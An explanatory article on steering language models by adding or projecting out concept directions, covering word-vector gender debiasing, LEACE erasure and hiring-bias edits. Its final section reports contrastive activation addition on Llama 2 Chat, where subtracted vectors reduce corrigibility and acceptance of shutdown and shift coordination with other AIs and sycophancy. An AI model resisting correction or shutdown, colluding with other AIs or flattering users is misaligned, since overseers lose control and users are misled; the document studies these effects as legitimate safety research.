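# Steering neural networks by adding and subtracting concept directions, and why several directions are hard to combine

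## Activations, directions and projections

Linear steering changes a neural network's output by editing the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its trained weights. The network turns each input into long lists of numbers, and many human concepts, such as positive sentiment or the French language, seem to correspond to directions in the space of those lists. Adding a concept's direction to the network's internal state tends to strengthen that concept in the output, while subtracting the direction, or removing the component along it, tends to weaken the concept. Steering takes far less computation than retraining and needs little data, but its results vary from concept to concept, and steering for several concepts at once is usually harder than steering for one.

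### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most work on steering concerns transformer language models, the design behind nearly all current chatbots. A transformer handles text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses the word "cat" as an example. A tokenizer replaces the word with an ID number, such as 1777, and a lookup table replaces that number with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which updates it based on the other tokens. The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one as the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

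An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta that several steering studies use, has 32 layers, and each activation in it has 4,096 numbers. Each activation is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the point for a given token changes from layer to layer.

Steering depends on how the layers connect. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this connection as a residual stream, which holds one vector per token. Each layer takes its input from the vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added.

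If h is the stream when it reaches a layer, and F(h) is what that layer computes, the next layer receives h + F(h). Now suppose someone adds a vector v, multiplied by a number c, just before the layer. The next layer receives

h + c v + F(h + c v).

The added vector, c v, remains a separate term in the input to every later layer, and it also changes what the current layer computes. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, can then carry the change to later tokens, including those where the experimenter added no vector.

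An added vector stays in the stream by default, but later layers may remove it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components clear space in the stream by taking in a piece of information and adding back its negative. They also pointed out that the stream must be crowded, since halfway through a 50-layer model about a hundred times as many neurons have contributed to it as it has dimensions. F is also not linear, so doubling c doubles the surviving term but does not necessarily double the change in F. The change to the stream can be calculated exactly at the layer where the vector is added, but its effects further on have to be found by experiment.

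### Length, dot product and projection

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from 1 for vectors that point in the same direction to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, and it is 0 for vectors at right angles, which are called orthogonal.

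A direction d is a vector of length one that represents a concept. The projection of an activation h onto d is the dot product h · d, which measures how much of h lies along d.

As a two-dimensional example, let the activation be (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), whose length is one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The activation's length is the square root of 5, about 2.24, so the cosine similarity is 2 / 2.24, or about 0.89. The projection grows when the activation gets longer, while the cosine similarity depends only on which way the activation points.

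In a space of 4,096 dimensions, unlike in two, a pair of random vectors typically has a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Near-orthogonality between two concept directions is therefore weak evidence that the model keeps those concepts separate. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to some of the field's geometric findings.

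### Adding a direction and projecting it out

Nearly all linear steering consists of two operations. The first adds a steering vector v, scaled by a coefficient c:

h → h + c v

A positive coefficient moves the activation toward the concept, and a negative one moves it away. With v = d and c = 3, the activation (2, 1) becomes (2, 1) + (1.8, 2.4) = (3.8, 3.4). Its projection on d rises by 3, from 2 to 5.

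The second operation, projecting out, removes whatever lies along the direction:

h → h − (h · d) d

Here the activation becomes (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose projection on d is zero. Addition moves every activation by the same amount, whereas projecting out moves each one by its own projection, so an activation with a projection of 5 loses 5d and one with a projection of zero doesn't change. Subtracting 2d from every activation would bring this one's projection to zero but leave any that didn't start at 2 above or below zero.

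The same example shows how steering one concept can also change the projection on another. Suppose a second concept lies along (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with d. The activation's projection on this direction is 2 before steering. Adding 3d raises it to 3.8, and projecting out d lowers it to 0.8, although both changes were meant only for the first concept. A concept along (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to d, has a projection of 1 in all three cases.

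A large push affects even orthogonal concepts, because transformers normally rescale the stream to a standard size before each layer processes it. The addition increases the activation's length from 2.24 to about 5.1, so the untouched part, still of length 1, falls from 45% of the total length to 20%. Rescaling then makes that part smaller in the input to every later layer. This is one reason strong steering might damage text that a gentle push leaves fluent.

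### From word vectors to language models

In 2013, before the transformer was invented, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that arithmetic on the vectors a network had learned for single words could solve analogies. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the nearest word to the result is "queen". The offset from "man" to "woman" seemed to act as a direction for gender.

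The finding was real but weaker than its fame suggests. The sum rarely matches a word's vector exactly, so the method picks the word with the highest cosine similarity to it. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) showed that the method's score therefore depends partly on which words are already close together, and so overstates how consistent the offsets are. Results also depended on the test. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one. Operations other than addition also worked. In *Rotate King to get Queen*, Ethayarajh (2019) solved analogies almost as accurately by rotating and reflecting the vectors, and more accurately with general linear transformations.

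In 2016, two groups, led by Anders Larsen and Tom White, found directions in the internal space of image generators that could be added to put a smile on a generated face. This arithmetic changed what the network produced, whereas in word analogies it had only been used to look up an existing word.

In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) steered language models with vectors computed from pairs of prompts. For example, they subtracted a model's activations on the prompt "Hate" from its activations on the prompt "Love", multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the residual stream at one layer while the model processed other text. In GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of outputs about weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. The effect was already present when the vector was added at the first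 layer, grew with later layers up to the sixth, and then declined.

In the same work, Turner and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.1 8B continue negative film reviews in a positive tone. Steering raised the success rate from 20% to 35%, but also raised perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to a language model, from about 18 to 29. Later methods mostly replace the single pair of prompts with a difference of means, which is the average activation on many examples with the concept minus the average on many without it.

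### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual explanation for why these models accept added vectors, though nobody trained them to, is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent concepts as directions. Chris Olah of Anthropic split the hypothesis into two parts in a *Circuits Updates* note (2024). "Composition as addition" means that a network represents several concepts together by adding their vectors, so feedback on an informal writing style would appear as the vector for feedback plus the vector for informal style. "Intensity as scaling" means that a concept's vector is longer when the concept is stronger or more certain. For example, the Monday vector should be shorter when a text probably refers to Monday than when it certainly does.

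Steering relies on both parts. If intensity is scaling, changing the coefficient should change how strongly a concept is expressed, and summing two vectors should steer for two attributes, such as tone and language, if composition is addition. Olah also separates these claims from the idea that every concept occupies a single line. The days of the week, for example, could form a ring and still add and scale properly.

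*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes two forms of the hypothesis. The weak form holds that networks represent some concepts as directions, and the strong form holds that they represent all concepts this way. Braun's version of the strong form says "the vast majority" rather than all. Smith thought the weak form was well supported and the strong form speculative, and in a later review wished the title had simply called the strong form wrong.

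The evidence since then mostly supports this. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists linear directions for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and the latitude of cities. It also lists rings for days and months, spirals for numbers in addition, and a small recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric shells, where distance from the centre indicates which item is stored, not how strongly. More recently, Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built steering vectors for ordinary language models that violate both parts of Olah's account.

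Hardly anything could refute the weak form, because a concept with no direction can always be counted as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. A model trained on the board game Othello shows why. Linear classifiers used to identify black and white stones from its activations were right only 62–75% of the time, while those used to identify "my" stones and "your" stones reached 99%. The information had a linear form, but for a concept that the first researchers had not thought to try.

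The weak form is enough for steering a single concept, as long as it holds for that concept. Steering for several attributes also requires that the push for one not change the others. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which concepts that do not interfere logically have orthogonal directions and a person can steer along each without loss. The directions are orthogonal under a specially constructed inner product that replaces the ordinary dot product, and Lee and colleagues point out that the theory behind it covers only a model's final layer. Steering, however, usually works best in the middle layers.

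### Reading a concept and changing behaviour

A direction can be used as a probe, to detect whether a concept is present from the projections onto it, or as a steering vector, to change the network's output. A direction that works well as a probe may not work well for steering, because a network may contain information that its later layers hardly use.

People take different risks after a loss that is still open than after one they have settled. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for this distinction inside Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They found a direction from 756 matched pairs of prompts that separated new prompts well but gave little control over the model's wagers. When they pushed the model along it, forwards and backwards, while it chose wagers of up to 1,000 Swiss francs, the median change was zero at every strength, and the average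 wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whichever way they pushed. A close variant of the direction also barely changed the model's answers when they asked it directly whether an outcome was settled, so the direction may have been a poor way to steer even the concept it was meant to represent.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the gap more systematically. In three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, they built a continuous range of directions, from one tuned to detect a concept to the plain difference of means, and compared them with the side effect on unrelated text held equal. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was nearer the difference of means than the best direction for detection was. For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21–64% as strongly as the difference of means. For sentiment,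 the two steered about equally well, so how much steering strength is lost by using the probe depends on the concept.

There is a statistical reason to expect this. Suppose a concept shifts activations equally along two axes, but activations vary widely along the first axis for unrelated reasons. A good detector gives the first axis little weight because it is noisy, so steering along the detector's direction leaves out much of the concept's shift. The effect of steering also depends on how later layers respond. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that restricting probes to directions with a large effect on later layers improved steering by a median of between 17% (Llama) and 118% (Gemma), while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

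Anyone steering a model therefore has to find out which direction to use, since the direction that best detects a concept may be poor at steering the model toward it. They also have to find out how far they can push before the text becomes incoherent, and what else in the output changes. With two or more attributes, they also have to check whether the effects of the separate pushes add together.

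## Removing gender from word vectors by projection

Researchers used projection to remove concepts from word vectors several years before they tried it on chatbots. Their best-known target was gender in word2vec, a collection of vectors that Google trained on news articles. Each word has one vector of 300 numbers, whatever the context. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took the arithmetic that turns "king" into "queen" and applied it to other words. It completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Engineers were starting to use such vectors in web search and in software that reads CVs, where an association like this could make the software rank a woman's page below a man's.

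### Finding the gender direction

One way to get a gender direction is to subtract the vector for "he" from the vector for "she", but any single pair of words differs in more than gender. For example, "man" can also mean humankind, and "grandfather", unlike "grandmother", can be a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation". Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John", and looked for what the differences between the paired vectors had in common.

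They did this with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions in a set of vectors. Call the ten differences δ₁ to δ₁₀. The first principal component is the direction g, of length one, for which the sum of squared projections

(δ₁ · g)² + (δ₂ · g)² + … + (δ₁₀ · g)²

is as large as possible. The second component is the best direction at right angles to the first, and so on.

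For example, suppose three word pairs give the differences (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0). Their squared projections sum to 12 on (1, 0) and to 2 on (0, 1). No direction gives a sum larger than 12, so (1, 0) is the first component, and it accounts for 12/14, or 86%, of the total. The part that all three differences share adds up, while the parts specific to individual pairs are spread over other directions. Swapping "she" and "he" in one pair would change nothing, because the projections are squared, but it would distort a plain average of the differences.

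In the real data, one component accounted for far more of the variance than any other, and Bolukbasi and colleagues took it as the gender direction. The projections of occupation words onto "she" minus "he" were also moderately correlated (0.51) with American crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically female or male each job was.

### Neutralizing and equalizing

Some words, such as "mother" and "queen", should keep their gender. The team picked out 218 of these with the help of dictionary definitions and trained a classifier to extend the list to the full vocabulary of 3 million, which gave 6,449 gender-specific words. From every other word they projected out the gender direction, then stretched the result back to length one:

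w → (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

Here ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. A further step, called equalizing, adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". It replaced the parts of the two vectors outside the gender direction g with their average and made their gender parts equal and opposite. The two vectors then differed only along g. Since "babysit" no longer had a component along g, it was equally similar to both. Equalizing also erased legitimate differences, including the legal sense of "grandfather".

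To test the result, the team generated the 150 strongest analogies to "she" and "he" and showed each one to ten crowd workers. A majority of workers saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before the edit and in 6% after it. The female counterpart of "doctor" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by at most 0.4 points.

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also affect how close neutral words are to each other. For example, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football". After the edit, "receptionist" moved down the list of occupations nearest to "softball". However, they had no reliable standard for how much of this indirect bias there should be, and reported only examples.

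### How much of the bias remained

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured the gender bias that remained after the projection. They took the 500 most female-biased and 500 most male-biased words in the original vectors, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. They then used an algorithm that groups nearby points to sort the edited vectors into two clusters, without giving it the bias labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% for the original vectors.

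They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on another 4,000. It identified the words' original bias with 98.25% accuracy before the edit and 88.88% after. The correlation between a word's original bias and the share of male-biased words among its nearest neighbours fell only from 0.741 to 0.686.

The reason is visible in the dot product. If w′ and v′ are what remains of two words after g is gone, their original similarity was

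w · v = (w · g)(v · g) + w′ · v′

and projecting out g removes only the first term. That term is usually tiny. Occupation words had an average cosine similarity of 0.08 with g, ignoring the sign, so two typical occupations with the same bias would lose 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064, of their similarity. "Nurse" no longer leaned toward "she", but it stayed close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

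Texts about nurses differ from texts about captains in many ways that correlate with gender, and the vectors encode these differences along directions other than g. The direction g comes from pairs like "she" and "he", so it captures what separates those pairs, which is only part of what separates stereotypically female words from stereotypically male ones. Gonen and Goldberg write that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it.

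Their numbers don't show how much more a better method should remove. The most extreme words included "bra" and "petite" on one side and "rookie" and "training camp" on the other, so the clusters partly separate clothing from sport. Word vectors that lost this distinction would be much less useful.

### Removing direction after direction

An obvious response is to remove more directions, which *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) finds by training classifiers. Its method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, then projects out the direction the classifier uses, so that classifier no longer works. It then trains a new classifier on the edited vectors to find another direction that still predicts gender, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

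After 35 rounds of projection on GloVe word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, which is about chance. The result depended on how the directions were chosen as well as how many were removed. Accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds with learned directions, but 80.7% after removing ten differences between hand-picked pairs such as "she" and "he".

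Some gender information remained, but it was harder to use. A small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, still identified a word's original bias with 85.0% accuracy, and the correlation between that bias and the bias of the word's neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. The method could also reduce accuracy on other tasks. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed 300 directions from short biographies encoded by BERT, an early transformer from Google, accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

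Most rounds of the iterative method may have been unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) projected out a single direction, the difference between the mean vectors of the two groups of words. This single projection prevented linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method did, and it changed other relations between words less.

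### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why removing one direction can be enough. A linear classifier scores a vector by its projection on some direction plus a constant, so its average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. Two groups with the same average vector therefore get the same average score from any linear classifier. The usual training losses are convex, so for a given average score, spreading the scores out never lowers the average loss. No linear classifier can then do better than giving every vector the same score. Conversely, if no linear classifier can beat a constant score under any convex loss, the group averages must be equal.

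Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the vectors least. For a concept that is either present or absent, its formula reduces to

x → x − [u · (x − m) / (u · δ)] δ, with u = Σ⁻¹δ

where m is the average of all the vectors, δ is the difference of means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. The vector u is a detector of the kind described earlier, which gives little weight to noisy axes. LEACE uses u to measure how far to move each vector and δ as the direction of the move. Plain projection uses the same direction for both jobs.

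In a small example from Belrose and colleagues, the concept is present in (1, 2) and (−1, 0) and absent in (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The averages of the two groups are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the difference of means lies along the second axis. Projecting it out sets every second number to zero, at an average squared change of 2. LEACE instead turns the first and third vectors into (1, 1) and the other two into (−1, −1). This also makes the group averages equal, but the average squared change is only 1, because the first number helps predict the part of the second that is unrelated to the concept.

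The same team applied LEACE at every layer of several language models to erase parts of speech, such as noun and verb. They fitted the edits one layer at a time, in order, because an edit at one layer changes the input to the next. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that used ordinary projections raised it to 3.24. Someone using only the older method would therefore have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

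### What LEACE guarantees

LEACE guarantees that, on the data used to fit the edit, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant prediction, for any convex loss. It also guarantees the smallest mean squared change of all edits that achieve this with a linear map plus a constant. The guarantee doesn't cover several other things that people might expect from "perfect" erasure.

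The guarantee is about a classifier's loss, so it doesn't rule out accurate classification. Suppose that, after the edit, every example without the concept scores 0 along some direction, while three quarters of those with it score 1 and one quarter score −3. Both averages are 0, so a standard classifier such as logistic regression learns to ignore the score. But a cut-off at 0.5 would classify 87.5% of a balanced sample correctly. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) make a related point about ranking and note that the guarantee does not necessarily hold on new data, where the averages will differ slightly.

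A larger gap in linear erasure is that nonlinear classifiers can still recover the concept. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, report that a protected attribute could be predicted from tweet embeddings with 84.5% accuracy after LEACE, compared with 88.0% before. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train a network to produce vectors that are independent of the concept but can be combined with the concept label to reconstruct the original. If both conditions hold perfectly, no classifier can recover the concept. However, their theory assumes that the concept is independent of everything else worth keeping, and gender is not independent of profession.

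Groups with equal averages overall can also differ within subgroups. He and colleagues studied chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung are much more likely to have a chest tube. The average vectors of patients with and without a tube differ for two reasons: the tube patients more often have a collapsed lung, and the vectors also encode the tube itself. LEACE makes these two differences sum to zero. If the edited vectors still separate collapsed from healthy lungs linearly, a difference due to the tube must remain to cancel the one due to the diagnosis. The team proved this in general and confirmed that, after LEACE, a tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

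The same problem may explain a result with BERT in the original LEACE experiments. A profession classifier recognised men's and women's professions unequally, and the edit reduced a measure of this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158.

### Why removing two concepts in turn can fail

Suppose one direction represents gender and another represents race, and we want to remove both from the word vectors. Projecting out one and then the other removes both only if the two directions are orthogonal.

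Let the activation be h = (1, 1, 1), with directions a = (1, 0, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8, 0), whose cosine similarity is 0.6. Removing a gives (0, 1, 1), which has a projection of 0.8 on b. Removing b then gives

(0, 1, 1) − 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−0.48, 0.36, 1).

The projection on b is now 0, but the projection on a is −0.48. Because b lies partly along a, subtracting b also moved the activation along a. Subtracting b first and then a gives (0, −0.12, 1), whose projection is 0 on a and −0.096 on b.

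Removing the whole plane that contains a and b solves this problem. The part of b at right angles to a is (0, 0.8, 0), which becomes (0, 1, 0) when scaled to length one. Removing a and then this direction leaves (0, 0, 1), whose projections on both a and b are zero. Repeating the original two steps would approach the same result gradually, because each further round multiplies what remains along a by 0.36, the square of the cosine similarity.

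Activations can also retain information about a concept when their projection on its direction is zero. Suppose a and b are the differences of means for their concepts. Removing a and then b from every activation changes the second concept's difference of means from b to (−0.384, 0.288, 0). Because this difference isn't zero, a linear classifier can still detect the second concept. Recomputing b from the data after removing a avoids this.

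Iterative nullspace projection trains each classifier on data that earlier rounds have edited. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, under standard training conditions, each new direction is orthogonal to the previous ones, so the directions can be removed in any order. LEACE can remove several concepts in a single edit, as long as the edit removes every direction in which the class averages differ.

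The harm from interference depends on how much the directions overlap. Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, erased attributes such as gender from text in several languages by combining projections fitted to all the languages with projections fitted to each one. The order of the projections matters mathematically, but both orders they tried reduced bias by similar amounts.

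Removing the whole plane solves the problem only when both concepts should be removed. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) describes an attempt to remove gender stereotypes from a language model while keeping factual gender, such as the fact that a king is a man. At the twelve layers it edited, the method erased about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes, but also 54–69% of the covariance with factual gender.

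### Concept erasure in language models

Researchers now do little work on fixed word vectors, but they still use projection on language models. For instance, refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction, which projection can remove. The term "concept erasure" now also has a second meaning. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses it to mean permanently changing a model's weights so that the model loses knowledge of a subject such as Harry Potter. This is a different task from editing activations as the model runs.

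LEACE has proved useful for embeddings of whole documents. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used it to remove information about language from embeddings of Swiss court summaries. German and French texts had formed separate clusters, which merged after the edit. Removing the first principal component, as in the 2016 work, helped less consistently and hurt performance on a general benchmark much more.

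The closest successor to the gender experiment for decisions generated by language models is *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Karvonen and Marks asked models to choose job applicants for interview. They found that adding realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, led the models to favour Black and female applicants, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. Instructions to avoid bias did not prevent this.

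They then edited four open models at every layer and token. Setting the projections on the race and gender directions to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, so they moved each projection to the midpoint between the two groups' averages:

v → v − (v · r − m_r) r − (v · g − m_g) g

Here r and g are the race and gender directions, and m_r and m_g are the midpoints. The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points in three of the models and by 3.7 points in Gemma 3 12B.

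Both projections in this formula are computed from the same unedited activation, so it too is exact only for orthogonal directions. If r and g had a cosine similarity of 0.1, a tenth of the gender correction would end up along the race direction. The small differences that remained suggest that any overlap did little harm here. With a and b from the example above and midpoints of zero, the formula would leave −0.84 along a and −0.6 along b, which is worse than removing the directions one after the other.

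A model that produces equal interview rates may still represent race or gender, and Karvonen and Marks did not aim to remove those representations. In another hiring experiment, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that the internal signals influencing hiring rates differed between demographic groups even where the models' behaviour did not directly show it. Conversely, testing only the representation does not show whether a model's answers have changed. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) found that LEACE and iterative nullspace projection made concepts in three language models harder for new linear classifiers to detect, but the models generated no text after the erasure.

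## Adding averaged differences to Llama 2

Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten word pairs to find one gender direction, because any single pair of words differs in more than gender. Pairs of prompts also differ in more than the intended concept, but Activation Addition, the 2023 method that added "Love" minus "Hate" to a language model, relied on a single pair. Later that year, a second group averaged the differences across hundreds of pairs and tested the resulting vector on Llama 2 Chat, the version of Meta's model trained for conversation. This average, called the difference of means, became a standard way to make a steering vector, and much of the evidence on how reliably steering works comes from retests of that experiment.

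### A single pair of prompts

Activation Addition pads the shorter of the two prompts with spaces so that both have the same number of tokens. It then subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's, which gives one difference vector per token, and adds these vectors only to the first tokens of the new prompt.

GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI, continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". After Turner and colleagues added the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, the continuation became "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

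Two experiments tested whether such a vector does more than insert a word. In the first, adding the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, recorded at layer 20, back at that layer produced angry text. Adding the difference between the two words' embeddings, which no layer had yet processed, made the text hardly angrier than usual. The first 20 layers therefore seem to build most of what makes the vector work. But activations also get larger with depth, so the embedding difference may have failed partly because it was smaller. In the second experiment, putting the word "weddings" before unrelated sentences raised the model's perplexity on them by 13%, while adding a wedding vector left it almost unchanged.

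The method was fragile. The vector for "Love" minus a blank space left the continuation of "I hate you because" as hostile as before, and a wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 produced broken sentences. The published examples were also better than typical ones, because Turner and colleagues searched for prompt pairs that worked and printed the best of three outputs for each.

Turner and colleagues first reported state-of-the-art results for making text less toxic and more positive, but they dropped that claim in a later revision. On prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reduced toxicity by 20%, compared with 29% for the best alternative. On posts from the message board /pol/, steering reduced it by only 6%, compared with 37%, and perplexity rose from 19 to 48.

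### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their pairs from multiple-choice questions. (Later work often cites the paper as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), after its conference version.) Each question has two answers, one that shows the behaviour of interest and one that shows its opposite. For example, one question asks whether the model consents to being changed so that it uses more slang. In answer A the model consents, and in answer B it refuses. The behaviour here is corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or change. The pair consists of two copies of the question, identical except that the positive copy ends with the letter A and the negative copy with the letter B.

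The model reads both copies, and the experimenters record its activation at the answer letter. With n questions q₁ to qₙ, the steering vector is

v = (1/n) Σ [a(qᵢ, positive letter) − a(qᵢ, negative letter)]

where a is the activation at the chosen layer. This is the same as the difference of means between the positive and the negative activations.

A single letter can carry information about a behaviour because attention has had access to the whole question by that point, and the letter commits the model to one of the answers. When Panickssery and colleagues supplied a letter and let Llama 2 7B Chat continue, it typically justified that answer. It gave reasons for agreeing with the user even when it would normally have disagreed.

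The group made vectors for seven behaviours, using between 290 and 1,000 questions for each. They rescaled the vectors to the same length so that a coefficient of 1 made an equally large change to the activations for every behaviour. They steered for only one behaviour at a time, adding its vector at every token after the user's prompt.

To choose the layer, they tried every layer with coefficients of 1 and −1 and measured the change in the answers to 50 new questions per behaviour. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the 7-billion-parameter model, and layer 14 or 15 was usually best in the 13-billion-parameter one. In the smaller model, the activations for refusing and complying overlapped at layer 9 and formed visibly separate groups at layer 10. The vector from layer 13 also worked when added at other layers, and it worked even better at some earlier ones. Its effect dropped steeply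 around layer 17, possibly because the model had already used the information that the vector changes.

Vectors made from the base model, which Meta had not yet trained for conversation, also steered the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15. The direction for a behaviour such as refusal therefore seems to exist in some form before a model is trained as an assistant.

### What averaging cancels

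The two copies of a question share their topic and wording, so the subtraction removes most of what the activations encode about them. Three things remain, which can be written as

Δᵢ = b + sᵢℓ + eᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the difference for question i, and b is the part due to the behaviour. The vector ℓ is the difference between the letters A and B, and sᵢ is 1 if the positive answer is A and −1 if it is B. The term eᵢ is the part specific to question i.

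The letter part is large enough that Panickssery and colleagues could always tell the two letters apart in the activations. But if half of the positive answers are A and half are B, the letter parts sum to zero. Suppose b is (1, 0) and ℓ is (0, 3). A question whose positive answer is A gives the difference (1, 3), and one whose positive answer is B gives (1, −3). Each difference points mostly along the letter axis, but their average is (1, 0), which is b.

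Averaging also shrinks the peculiarities of individual questions. If these are independent, the length of their average falls with the square root of the number of questions, so with 400 questions it is about a twentieth of the length for one question. This is the main advantage over using a single pair such as "Love" and "Hate", because one pair gives no way to separate the difference due to sentiment from the difference due to those particular words.

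Averaging can't remove anything that accompanies the behaviour in every pair. In the refusal questions, the positive answer declines a harmful request and the negative answer gives the harmful advice. One question asks how to get a plagiarised essay past a checker, and its negative answer recommends synonyms. The vector may therefore capture the difference between harmful and harmless content, or between moral language and practical tips, as well as the decision to refuse.

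Averaging also hides variation in b. If the behaviour's part is (1, 2) in half of the questions and (1, −2) in the other half, the average is again (1, 0), and its second number is wrong for every question. A large dataset makes this average more precise, but it doesn't make it fit individual questions any better.

### Effects on the seven behaviours

The table below shows the results for Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 with coefficients of −1, 0 and 1. The multiple-choice columns give the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. For the open-ended columns, the model wrote answers to 50 questions per behaviour, and GPT-4 scored how strongly the answers showed the behaviour, from 0 to 10.

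| Behaviour | Choice, −1 | Choice, 0 | Choice, +1 | Open, −1 | Open, 0 | Open, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Accepting shutdown | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
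| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

Hallucination here means accepting or inventing false facts, and sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Panickssery and colleagues labelled the shutdown behaviour "survival instinct", but they gave high scores to answers that accepted deactivation, and adding the vector made the model more likely to accept being shut down.

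Most of the multiple-choice effects are large; the probability of the corrigible answer, for example, ranges from 0.20 to 0.91. But the table doesn't fully support Panickssery and colleagues' conclusion that the method steered all seven behaviours consistently. Adding the sycophancy vector made the sycophantic answer less likely in both the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models (from 0.63 to 0.60 in the larger one), and adding the vector for immediate rewards barely changed the smaller model's multiple-choice answers.

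The open-ended results differ from the multiple-choice results. The refusal vector changed the multiple-choice probability by 47 points between its two extremes but barely affected the free answers. The sycophancy vector raised the score for free answers, contrary to its effect on multiple choice. Subtracting the vector for coordination with other AIs slightly raised the coordination score for free answers instead of lowering it. A vector that works on multiple-choice questions therefore may not have the same effect on ordinary text.

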